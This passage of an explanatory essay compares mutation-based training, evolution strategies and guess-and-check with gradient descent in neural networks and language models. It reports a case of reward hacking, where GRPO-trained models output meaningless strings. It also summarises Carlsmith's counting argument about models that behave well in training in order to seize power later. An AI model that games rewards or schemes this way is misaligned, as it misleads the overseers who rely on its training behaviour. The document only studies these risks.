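*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses the simplest version of this method. The computer adds an independent random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation $\sigma$ is the typical size of a mutation. If the mutated network's loss is no higher than the original's, the mutated network replaces the original. If the loss is higher by $\Delta L$, the mutated network replaces the original with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta L}$.

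The number $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. When it is zero, every mutation passes and the weights change at random, while an infinite $\beta$ rejects every mutation that raises the loss. Physicists have used the same rule since the 1950s to simulate particles, with $\beta$ as the inverse of temperature.

The one-parameter network from before, with loss $(\theta-5)^2/2$ and $\theta = 3$, shows where the gradient comes from. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and, for simplicity, each mutation is either +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. The upward mutation lowers the loss, so it always passes. The downward one raises the loss by about 0.02, so it passes with probability of about $1 - 10 \times 0.02 = 0.8$. The average move is therefore $(0.01 - 0.8 \times 0.01)/2 = 0.001$. If the slope were twice as steep, the downward mutation would pass only 60% of the time, and the average move would double.

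The general derivation works in the same way. Write $\varepsilon$ for the list of mutations and $g$ for the gradient of the loss. A small mutation changes the loss by about $\varepsilon\cdot g$, the sum of each mutation times its slope. A mutation that goes uphill passes with probability $e^{-\beta\,\varepsilon\cdot g}$, or about $1-\beta\,\varepsilon\cdot g$. So

$$\mathrm{E}[\Delta\theta] \approx \mathrm{E}[\varepsilon] - \beta\,\mathrm{E}\big[\varepsilon\,(\varepsilon\cdot g)\,;\ \varepsilon\cdot g>0\big]$$

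where the last average counts only uphill mutations and treats the others as zero. The first term vanishes because the mutations average to zero. For the second, note that every mutation has an equally likely mirror image $-\varepsilon$, that one of the pair goes uphill and the other downhill, and that $\varepsilon(\varepsilon\cdot g)$ is the same for both. Counting only the uphill ones therefore halves the average. The mutations of different weights are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, so the full average is $\sigma^2 g$, and

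$$\mathrm{E}[\Delta\theta] \approx -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\, g$$

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. Each step also adds noise with a standard deviation of about $\sigma$ to every weight.

In the small example, with $\sigma = 0.01$ and mutations drawn from a bell curve, the learning rate is 0.0005. The average drift at the start is 0.001 a step, compared with noise of 0.01. The drift weakens as the parameter approaches 5, so moving from 3 to 3.5 takes roughly 575 steps on average, whereas gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 took one. After those 575 steps, separate runs will typically be about 0.2 above or below 3.5. They eventually fluctuate around 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and never settle there.

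If the test rejects everything that raises the loss, the average step becomes

$$\mathrm{E}[\Delta\theta] \approx -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{g}{|g|}$$

The step is still in the direction of steepest descent, but it has the same length on steep and gentle slopes, because the test now depends only on whether the loss rose, not on how much. Whitelam and colleagues liken this to clipped gradient descent, a variant in which engineers limit the length of the step. In the example, the parameter drifts by 0.004 a step, at least until it gets close to 5, so it takes about 125 steps to cover the same half unit.

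This method doesn't need a population, as Whitelam and colleagues point out, because one network can be altered and tested repeatedly. But the original and its mutant do compete, and the computer calculates the loss of both, whereas the competitors in a gradient step are imaginary. The Price equation therefore gives a different answer. We can treat the original and its mutant as a population of two, in which the survivor takes both places. When a mutant at 3.01 survives, the average rises from 3.005 to 3.01. When a mutant at 2.99 is rejected, the average rises from 2.995 to 3, and when it survives, the average falls by the same amount. With the probabilities above, the selection term is 0.001 per step, which accounts for all of the drift because the mutations cancel out. In gradient descent, the whole step was in the transmission term, so the same average movement can come entirely from sorting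 or entirely from alteration.

### One run and the average of many

The derivation is exact only for vanishingly small mutations, so Whitelam and colleagues tested it with finite ones. They trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave, accepting only mutations that didn't raise the loss. Individual runs fluctuated around the path gradient descent took. The average of 1,000 runs stayed close to that path, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a deeper network, with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs produced nearly the same weights as gradient descent.

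They also tried a shallow network with a finite $\beta$ of 1,000. Single runs looked very little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs still followed it approximately. With larger mutations, even the average no longer followed gradient descent. The networks could still learn, but by a different path, and they stopped learning when the mutations were very large.

Whitelam and colleagues infer that the two methods will produce networks that are the same and that generalise equally well. That seems right when the noise is small. But someone who trains a network this way normally does only one run, and the formulas suggest how far the resulting network can be from the average over runs. With 7,489 parameters and the strict test, a typical step moves the network about 150 times as far sideways as downhill. Sideways moves partly cancel while downhill moves add up, but if the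 slope kept the same direction, the downhill movement would take over 20,000 steps to catch up. The imbalance is far larger in a network with billions of weights. Whether it matters depends on what sideways movement does to the network.

### When natural selection counts as gradient descent

Some writers on AI have used a derivation of this kind to argue that natural selection is a form of SGD under certain assumptions. They assume that a genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers, that a given genome's fitness never changes, and that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. In the simplest model, a parent splits into two offspring, one of which carries a mutation. Only one survives to become the next parent, and the fitter one is more likely to survive. On average, the lineage then moves up the fitness gradient.

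Two larger models give the same result. One allows a population of any size, but mutations must be so rare that each has either spread to everyone or died out before the next appears. The other allows many mutations to circulate at once, but organisms must exchange genes so thoroughly that each mutation spreads or vanishes because of its own effects alone. This last model is the most like real organisms of the three, since it has both variety and sex, but it excludes the splitting of one species into two. All three models exclude cases in which a trait's advantage depends on how common it is, such as the sex ratio, where the rarer sex has the advantage.

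Critics accept that the expected step points along the gradient, but object to the word "equivalent". One objection is that the noise from SGD's batches can link weights. Suppose half the examples push two weights up and the other half push both down. The average slope is zero, but each small batch tends to move the two weights in the same direction, whereas blind mutation moves them independently. A defender can reply that a changing environment would link traits in a similar way, and Grimmer also treated batch noise as the counterpart of a changing environment. This reply is fair, but it changes the model, because the environment in the original derivation doesn't vary.

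Selection models also differ from gradient descent in the length of the step, which need not be proportional to the slope. It depends on how the chance of survival rises with fitness, and the models require only that this chance not fall as fitness rises. In the two results of Whitelam and colleagues, one test gives steps proportional to the slope and the other gives steps of constant length. Defenders answer that Adam and other practical optimisers also change the length of steps, and that nobody's conclusions about AI depend on which optimiser an engineer used. Critics find this unconvincing because Adam is often much faster than plain SGD and can arrive at solutions with different properties, and because engineers would not keep inventing optimisers if the differences were trivial.

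Some people also disagree about the meaning of "fitness". In the simplest model, every parent has exactly one lasting descendant, and "fitness" is a score that influences which descendant lasts, not the relative fitness of the Price equation. Defenders of the model use an older sense of the word, in which an organism is fit if it suits its surroundings. Either usage is fine as long as nobody confuses the two.

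The most damaging objection is that the result was almost unavoidable. If mutations are equally likely in all directions and too small for curvature to matter, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step has to point along it. By this standard, nearly every method that uses only local information about the loss is equivalent to gradient descent, so we learn little about natural selection in particular by showing that it is too.

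Defenders of the proof concede that they have not matched the noise or the step size, and claim only that natural selection belongs to a broad family of noisy gradient methods. That seems correct, but it doesn't justify carrying over conclusions that depend on the step size, the pattern of the noise or the presence of a population. Most interesting conclusions about trained networks probably depend on at least one of these.

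### Keeping the best of many candidates

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic reached a similar limit in a different way in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023). They considered methods that test many random changes to a network separately and adopt the best one. In the limit of small steps and infinitely many candidates, the best change is the SGD step. In these methods, the competition among steps that the forum commenter saw in gradient descent actually takes place.

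The limit is far from practical conditions. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 30 degrees and 100 parameters, the chance is below one in $10^{30}$. They nevertheless trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits using 20 candidates per step, and it reached over 60% accuracy in 800 steps.

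Their explanation is that the direction of an SGD step varies more than one might think. They froze a network and computed the SGD step for many batches of training images. With batches of 1,024 images, the steps were nearly the same. With batches of four, the most common angle between two steps was about 80 degrees. If so many directions are valid SGD steps, a random search doesn't need to find any particular one. This helps explain why the search works at all, but 60% is a poor score on a task where small networks trained with gradients usually get well over 90%.

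Kucharavy and colleagues also tried to apply a result from population genetics to neural networks. In the biological model, a well-adapted species enters a new environment, where only a few mutations help. The counterpart is transfer learning, in which a trained network must learn something new. They hid two of the ten digits from a network during training and revealed them later. In a network with random weights, about half of all random changes improved performance. In a fully trained network, all of them were harmful. When the hidden digits appeared, the mix of helpful and harmful changes roughly matched the biological model's prediction. These networks had learned by SGD, so the resemblance is in how random changes affect a trained network, not in how the network was trained.

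In the same experiments, Kucharavy and colleagues compared networks at flat minima, where disturbing the weights raises the loss slowly, with networks at sharp ones. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better. The flat networks handled noisy images better but did not pick up the hidden digits any faster. Kucharavy and colleagues conclude that flatness reflects redundancy, as it does in organisms that tolerate many mutations. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the flat and sharp networks also differed in batch size and other training settings.

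Finally, they advise against blending several successful changes into one. The successful changes were nearly at right angles to each other, so they saw no reason to expect a mixture to work. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, even if they share a small useful component. Averaging the changes keeps any component they share and shrinks the rest. Later work tested this on much larger networks.

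### Evolution strategies

In an evolution strategy (ES), in the form that researchers now use on language models, the computer makes $N$ copies of the current network, the parent, and adds different random noise $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to the weights of each. It scores every copy on the task, which gives a reward $R_i$, and converts the rewards to standardised scores $Z_i$ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The next parent is

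$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Then the computer discards all the copies and makes new ones.

Suppose the one-parameter network is at 3, $\sigma = 0.01$, and there are two copies, at 3.01 and 2.99. The first has the lower loss, so their scores are +1 and −1. If $\alpha$ is 0.005, the new parent is at 3.005, where neither copy was. The worse copy contributed as much as the better one, because moving away from 2.99 is as useful as moving towards 3.01, whereas a fly that DDT kills makes no comparable contribution.

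The arithmetic is still the same as in selection. The sum in the formula is a covariance between score and noise. When $\alpha$ is half of $\sigma$, a common choice, the step equals the selection term of the Price equation for a population of copies with relative fitness $1 + Z_i/2$. This works as long as no copy scores more than two standard deviations below the mean, since fitness can't be negative. The two copies in the example have fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5, the same as the long-horned and short-horned beetles. The beetles use up their variation by breeding, but the copies don't, because the computer supplies fresh noise of the same size each time.

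ES therefore has blind variation, real rivals and a real selection term. On average, before the rewards are standardised, it also climbs the gradient of the average reward over the copies around the parent. For small $\sigma$, this is nearly the gradient of the parent's own reward. People therefore apply both a method that selects and a method that follows gradients to the same large models.

### Better parents from worse copies

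Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that a model can keep improving even when every copy in a generation is worse than its parent, and that such generations are normal. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 randomly changed copies per step. Early on, many copies beat the parent. Later, almost none did for hundreds of steps, but the parent kept improving. The same thing happened on an arithmetic task, with another language model, and with a network of only 60,000 parameters learning to recognise digits.

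A toy calculation shows how this is possible. It adds 10,000 parameters to the one-parameter network, all already at their best values, and each added parameter contributes half its squared error to the loss. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the noise in these parameters raises the loss of every copy by about 0.5. The increase is almost the same for each copy because so many small random effects average out. The noise in the original parameter raises or lowers the loss by only about 0.02. All 30 copies are therefore clearly worse than the parent, but the differences between them mostly reflect whether the original parameter moved the right way. Averaging the 30 copies cancels most of the damage. With $\alpha = 0.005$, the new parent's loss is on average about 0.005 lower than the old one's.

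A strict accept-or-reject test would have discarded all of these copies and made no progress. When Dailey and colleagues used less noise so that some copies would beat the parent, the model learned more slowly, because rewards on a language task are jagged at a fine scale, which hides the effect of small changes. When they followed only the best of the 30 copies, with its noise scaled down to the length of a normal step, the model still improved, but clearly less than with the average. So the advice against blending does not hold for models of this size.

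Dailey and colleagues suggest that this mechanism differs from both gradient descent and ordinary evolutionary search. The selection framing wrongly suggests here that a better variant must exist before training can favour it. The Price equation doesn't require this, because it compares the copies only with each other. But a real population of such copies would get worse, since its members would keep their damaged genomes. ES avoids this by merging all the copies into a single network.

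### Results on the same language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use ES on all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Researchers had long assumed that ES could not work on large models. The team used 30 copies of the model, while earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods that compute gradients from rewards for a model's own outputs.

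ES did better than the other methods on all seven models Qiu and colleagues tried. It raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, went from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES but stayed at or below 0.5% with the other methods. They used the same settings for every ES run but searched for good settings separately in each reinforcement learning experiment.

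Later comparisons were less one-sided. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases, usually by a few points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found ES slightly ahead on all four of their tasks if it ran for 300 steps. All three teams used Countdown:

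| Comparison | Model | ES accuracy | GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 78.6% | 74.5% |

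GRPO scored 14.8% in one laboratory and 56.4% in another with the same model and task. That gap is much larger than most of the gaps between GRPO and ES, so differences in code, settings and evaluation probably explain much of ES's early advantage. The two methods seem able to reach similar accuracy.

ES and GRPO may reach their results differently. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to answer briefly, rewarding it only for how close its answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, an example of reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers did not want), unless the researchers added a penalty for straying from the original model. ES did not do this in any run, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES rewards a whole group of networks with similar weights, so a trick that works for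 one exact setting of the weights will tend to fail in the rest of the group. This makes sense, but the evidence is one task with four runs per setting, and a trick that is easy to perform would still work after small random changes to the weights.

Researchers measure the range of answers a model can give by letting it try each problem many times and counting the problems it solves at least once. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare ES with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school problems, ES usually matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. With enough attempts, several models trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer problems than they had before training, which didn't happen with ES. For the largest models, Hayes and colleagues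 compared their own ES runs with models that other teams had trained, so that comparison is less controlled.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with matched computation. GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy more than ES did. But training with GRPO on easy problems left the model worse than before at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, whereas ES on average improved results at 1, 16 and 32 attempts. GRPO directly raises the probability of answers that scored well, which lowers the probability of others. ES changes the weights without reference to any particular answer, so the model may still be able to produce rarer correct answers.

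### How far the weights move

ES and GRPO differ most in how they change the weights. Hoy and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn, with 100 ES steps for each. After the first task, ES had moved the weights 87 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. GRPO left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged, compared with fewer than 4% for ES. The two methods moved the model in directions almost exactly at right angles to each other.

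Nearly all of the ES movement is a random walk. If the rewards carried no information, each step would add pure noise, and after $T$ steps in a model with $d$ weights the expected squared distance from the start would be

$$\mathrm{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}$$

With the values that Hoy and colleagues used ($\alpha = 0.00075$, 100 steps, about four billion weights and 30 copies), this predicts a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. For all four tasks together, it predicts 173, and they measured 173.0. So we can calculate how far ES will move a model without knowing what the model is learning. For a model with seven billion weights, Dailey and colleagues estimate that each step moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

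The accuracy figures suggest that plain ES can work on models with billions of weights, at least in short runs. *Hyper-ES* (2026), another paper on training language models to reason, concludes that plain ES is ineffective and unstable at this scale, because random changes in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to any useful direction and the useless movement accumulates. But most directions in the space of weights seem to be nearly flat, so moving along them has little effect. In line with this, Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the ES and GRPO models in various proportions and found no drop in accuracy anywhere along the straight line between the two.

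However, because the flatness is not complete, the movement may make the model forget some of what it knew. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown while checking it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning that it could already do. With ES, progress on Countdown had mostly stopped after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, eventually by about 10%. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed level. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, ES lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while GRPO raised it slightly. But on a test of following instructions, ES raised the score by two points and GRPO lowered it by one.

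Ba and colleagues doubt that the distance the weights move is itself what causes forgetting. They found that only a small share of the changes, the larger ones, mattered for the new task, and that other abilities mostly survived with suitable settings. They blame the earlier losses on overfitting to small training sets, and Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 examples per task. But ES kept moving the weights after performance had stopped improving, and Hoy and colleagues found that its path affected unrelated abilities much as a path in a random direction would. Overfitting and distance could both contribute to forgetting. Distance alone is a bad measure of damage, since moving the model a given distance in GRPO's direction harmed its general abilities more than moving it equally far in ES's direction.

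### Same average step, different model

Two training procedures with the same average step produce the same kind of model if the noise is small enough. In simulations by Whitelam and colleagues, blind mutation gave almost the same network as gradient descent after averaging. In large language models, noise makes up nearly all of the weights' movement, so two methods can produce models that are about equally good at the task but differ in what they forget and how varied their answers are.

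The comparisons with GRPO can't show how much of this is due to noise alone. GRPO samples answers from one model and adjusts their probabilities, while ES scores models with altered weights, so their average steps differ somewhat. A cleaner experiment would be to add ES-like noise to exact gradient steps and check whether the resulting model is more like the ES model or the GRPO one. The random-walk formula predicts that it would end up about as far from its starting point as an ES model does. It's harder to guess whether it would also keep the wider range of answers, which may come from scoring a neighbourhood of networks rather than from the random walk.

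The shared average therefore helps the argument about selection less than it first seems to. It shows that blind variation and sorting can replace a gradient, so a trained skill alone isn't evidence of how the training worked. Predicting anything beyond the skill requires knowing which procedure the engineers ran, with how much noise and for how long.

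## Networks found by guessing compared with networks trained by gradient descent

Training by random mutation still changes a network step by step, but a method called guess and check does not. A computer sets all of a network's weights at random and tests the network on the training data. If the network gets every training example right, it fits the data and the computer keeps it. Otherwise, the computer discards it and draws a completely new one.

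Guessing selects among networks without changing any of them, like admitting only children who can already read to a classroom. In the Price equation, the selection term therefore accounts for the whole difference between the random networks and those that are kept, whereas for gradient descent on one network that term is zero. If both methods produce networks that do equally well on new examples, how a network came to fit its data may hardly matter for what it has learned.

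### Why fitting the data isn't enough

A network generalises if it does well on examples outside its training data. A large network can fit its training data without generalising. The blog post *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes how Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced such networks by adding a loss term that rewarded mistakes on held-out images. The networks classified nearly all of their training images correctly but did about as well as chance on new ones. Many had weights close to those that SGD passed through while training a network that reached 98.5% accuracy on new images.

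Saying that training only selects for good performance on the training data explains why the network fits that data, but not why it generalises, since networks that generalise badly can fit it too. In guess and check, the selected networks' behaviour on new examples depends on the pool of random networks they came from.

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis. Each setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the volume of a kind of network is the probability that a random draw from that space produces it. The hypothesis is that settings that fit the training data and generalise well have far more volume than settings that fit the data and generalise badly. If so, almost any search would find a good setting unless it was designed to find bad ones, and gradient descent would contribute little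 to how well trained networks generalise.

Some arguments about dangerous AI need a similar assumption. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates arguments about the path SGD takes from arguments about the properties of the models it could produce. According to a counting argument, which is of the second kind, many goals could lead a model to behave well in training so that it can gain power later, while few would make it behave well for the intended reasons, so training will probably produce a model with one of the many bad goals. Carlsmith finds a looser version of this argument more convincing than the strict one.

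The blog post answers with a parallel argument about arithmetic. There are 100 million addition problems that use two whole numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. If a network has learned the right answers to 992 of these problems, there are $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ ways to answer the rest, and almost all of them get nearly every answer wrong. Networks trained on such data do generalise, although by this count they should fail on new problems.

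The parallel argument fails because it treats every possible table of answers as equally likely. Critics of the post replied that careful counting arguments also consider how many settings of the weights produce each table. A simple rule may need only some of the weights, so many more settings produce it than produce a table of arbitrary answers, which constrains more weights. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that, under random weights, some functions are many orders of magnitude more likely than others, and simple ones are the most likely.

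Both sides therefore need to know how often a procedure produces each kind of network. Volume is exactly the right measure for guess and check, but it is right for gradient descent only if gradient descent ends in each region roughly in proportion to the region's volume. Researchers can test this on small networks.

### How many guesses it takes

Suppose a random network labels each image "zero" or "seven" as if by tossing a coin. It then labels all $n$ images correctly with probability $1/2^n$. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of tries is $1/p$, so finding a network that fits all the images takes an average of $2^n$ random networks.

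| Training images | Expected draws | Time at a million draws a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 18 minutes |
| 100 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | about $4 \times 10^{16}$ years |

With ten kinds of image instead of two, even 30 images would take $10^{30}$ draws.

Real networks don't behave like coins. As Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out, random networks can be biased towards giving every image the same label. Such a network can't fit a training set that contains both digits, so with few images guessing may take longer than the table says. With more images, a bias towards simple rules can make it much faster. Suppose that one random network in $2^{20}$, or about a million, follows a rule that labels every image correctly, and the others toss coins. Then

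$$\text{expected draws} \approx \frac{1}{2^{-20} + 2^{-n}}$$

This is still about 1,000 for 10 images, but it is only 1.05 million for 30 images, 100 images or any larger number.

The mix of surviving networks also depends on the number of training images. With 10 images, networks that label at random and fit the training images by luck outnumber networks that follow the rule by about 1,000 to 1, so a typical survivor is useless on new images. With 30 images, the ratio is reversed. The volume hypothesis is therefore false with 10 images and true with 30, although the networks and the task are the same.

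Guessing is still impractical for hard tasks. If a good rule for predicting text turned up once in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ draws, nearly every survivor of a large enough training set would follow it, but finding even one survivor would take more draws than anyone could make.

### A tie that came from poor starting weights

Chiang and colleagues tried guess and check on a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, that had over 10,000 parameters. They drew each weight at random between −1 and 1. The networks had to tell apart two kinds of image from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images. The network was flexible enough to get all the training images right and all the test images wrong, yet guessed networks generalised about as well as those trained by SGD.

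This result held between networks matched to have similar losses. Once a network of this type classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing any answer, so the team rescaled the weights before measuring the loss. In the slides of a talk on the study, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledged that SGD would do "much much better" without the matching, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. Reaching a lower loss is part of what gradient descent does, and the matched comparison removes that part, so it can't show that the two methods produce equally good networks.

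Peleg and Hein also found that the comparison depends on how the starting weights are set. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that could tell 0 from 7 on 16 training images. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD's networks averaged 83.6% on test images and the guessed ones 82.8%. With a standard method of setting the starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3% and the guessed networks' average barely changed. Large starting weights produce extreme outputs. Once every training image is classified correctly, the loss is close to zero, the gradient is tiny, and SGD practically stops, even if some images are only just classified correctly. Guessing isn't affected, because the scale of the weights doesn't change the answers.

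They also started SGD from networks they had found by guessing. These networks already made no errors on the training images, but their loss was above zero, so SGD kept changing them. Almost all of them improved on the test images, and they ended up much like networks that SGD had trained from ordinary starting weights. Altering individual networks therefore produced an improvement that sorting had not, which is evidence that gradient steps matter. The experiment is not evidence of strong path dependence, because the starting point seems to have made little difference here.

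To separate the effect of SGD from that of the architecture, Peleg and Hein made networks wider, with more units per layer, or deeper, with more layers. An effect of the architecture alone should appear in both guessed and SGD-trained networks. Widening improved the SGD-trained networks but hardly affected the guessed ones, and it didn't change the probability that a random network fits the training data, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Deepening made the guessed networks worse and the SGD-trained ones either worse or no better, so Peleg and Hein attributed this harm to the architecture. They didn't conclude that depth is bad in general, since deep networks do well with plenty of data.

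### A case where guessing provably fails

With so few images, such results could depend on details of the set-up. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore looked for proofs in a simpler model, matrix factorisation, in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025). The "network" in this model is a product of several matrices (tables of numbers), which has to match a hidden matrix. The training data give only partial information about that hidden matrix.

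Suppose the hidden table has 2 and 4 in its top row and 3 and an unknown number in its bottom row. If the rows are multiples of each other, as in a multiplication table, the unknown number is 6. Mathematicians say such a table has rank one. But the three known numbers would fit equally well with any other number in the last place, such as 100.

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check fails as the matrices get wider, because the entries of a product of wide random matrices behave almost like independent random numbers. Guess and check keeps the products that match 2, 4 and 3, but their last entry is as random as before. In the limit, the method does no better than drawing a single table without looking at the data. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting values recovers the hidden table in a two-matrix version of the problem, with a probability that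 approaches 1 as width grows. So in some cases the volume hypothesis is false, and recovering the table depends on gradient descent.

Greater depth, by contrast, makes guessing work better. A product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so almost every product that matches 2, 4 and 3 will have a last entry near 6. The probability that guess and check fails shrinks at least as fast as one over the depth. In experiments with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements, guessing got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict.

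The result about depth relies on strong assumptions. The layers only multiply, without the extra operation that real networks apply to each sum, and the hidden table has exactly the simple form that deep random products tend to have. That tendency would presumably help less if the hidden table were more complicated. Guessing does well when random networks happen to resemble the right answer, which may be why depth helped guessing here but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's experiments. They took the lower chance of fitting as a sign that deeper random networks compute more complex functions, which would not suit an easy task with digits.

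### More training data

Other evidence favoured the volume hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reported that the most typical state of a small network had much higher test accuracy than one reached by ordinary training. Pakman and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Yang and colleagues used training sets too large for guess and check, and often found that the typical state did at least as well as the trained one. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement.

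They studied networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images of ten kinds, from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Even the smallest network has about $2^{76{,}000}$ possible settings, so guessing was infeasible. They instead used Wang–Landau sampling, a method from physics, to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$.

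The computer begins with the same estimate for every pair of accuracies. It flips a few random weights, typically between three and nine, and accepts the new network with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the new accuracies. Then it multiplies the estimate for the pair at which it now stands by a factor above 1, which makes a return to that pair less likely. When it has visited all pairs about equally often, it shrinks the factor and starts a new round, until the factor is almost exactly 1. If 1,000 settings have one pair of accuracies and 10 have another, the visits even out only when the first estimate is 100 times the second. So at the end, the estimates are in the right proportions. Each step resembles training by mutation, but the acceptance rule spreads the search over all accuracies instead of driving it towards a lower loss. The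 longest run took 645 hours.

Among the settings with no training errors, the most common test accuracy is the one guess and check would almost always deliver. Pakman and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of gradient descent, in a version suited to two-valued weights. For the basic network on MNIST, guessing would reach 28.5% with 30 images and gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The advantage of gradient descent, in percentage points, was:

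| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, basic | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, basic | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The gap shrinks at every step except one, for the deeper network on MNIST. With SGD in place of full gradient descent, it also shrinks a lot between 30 and 300 images, but then grows slightly in three of the six cases. Pakman and colleagues' explanation of the trend resembles the toy calculation with coin-tossers. With little data, the networks that fit vary widely in test accuracy, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. More data rule out most of the bad networks, and those that remain have similar test accuracies.

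However, measuring the gap in percentage points makes the convergence look more general than it is, because all methods make fewer errors with more data. On MNIST, guessing with the basic network would make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this ratio, the advantage of gradient descent grew between 30 and 600 images for all three networks on MNIST, but shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The study is therefore good evidence that the amount of data matters, but it doesn't show that the two methods would eventually perform equally well.

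Theory suggests that guessing does benefit from data. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) considered a large network drawn at random from all those that fit the data, when a smaller network could fit it too. The small network can be built into the large one in a vast number of slightly different ways, and these versions take up a lot of the space of possible weights. If the small network has width $w$ and depth $d$, the large one has width $W$ and depth $D$, and there are $n$ training examples, the error rate is at most about $wdWD/n$, apart from constants and logarithms. With a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep and a large one 1,000 wide and 10 deep, $wdWD$ is 300,000, compared with about 9 million weights in the large network. The bound still gets worse as the large network gets wider, so it doesn't conflict with the failure that Alexander and colleagues proved. Madhow and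 Wang note that nobody could run such a learner.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the test examples, so good generalisation can't be a property of a region of weights alone. They prefer to say that random networks are biased towards simple functions, and that good solutions take up a lot of volume when the task is simple in the same sense.

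### From small networks to language models

Guess-and-check and SGD gave different results in small networks with the same layout and data, which is enough to refute the general claim that any method that fits the data will produce much the same network. The experiments can't show how large the difference is in a language model, because they used at most 600 images, while developers train language models on trillions of words. A language model also doesn't predict all of its training text perfectly, so there is no clear set of "networks that fit" to draw from.

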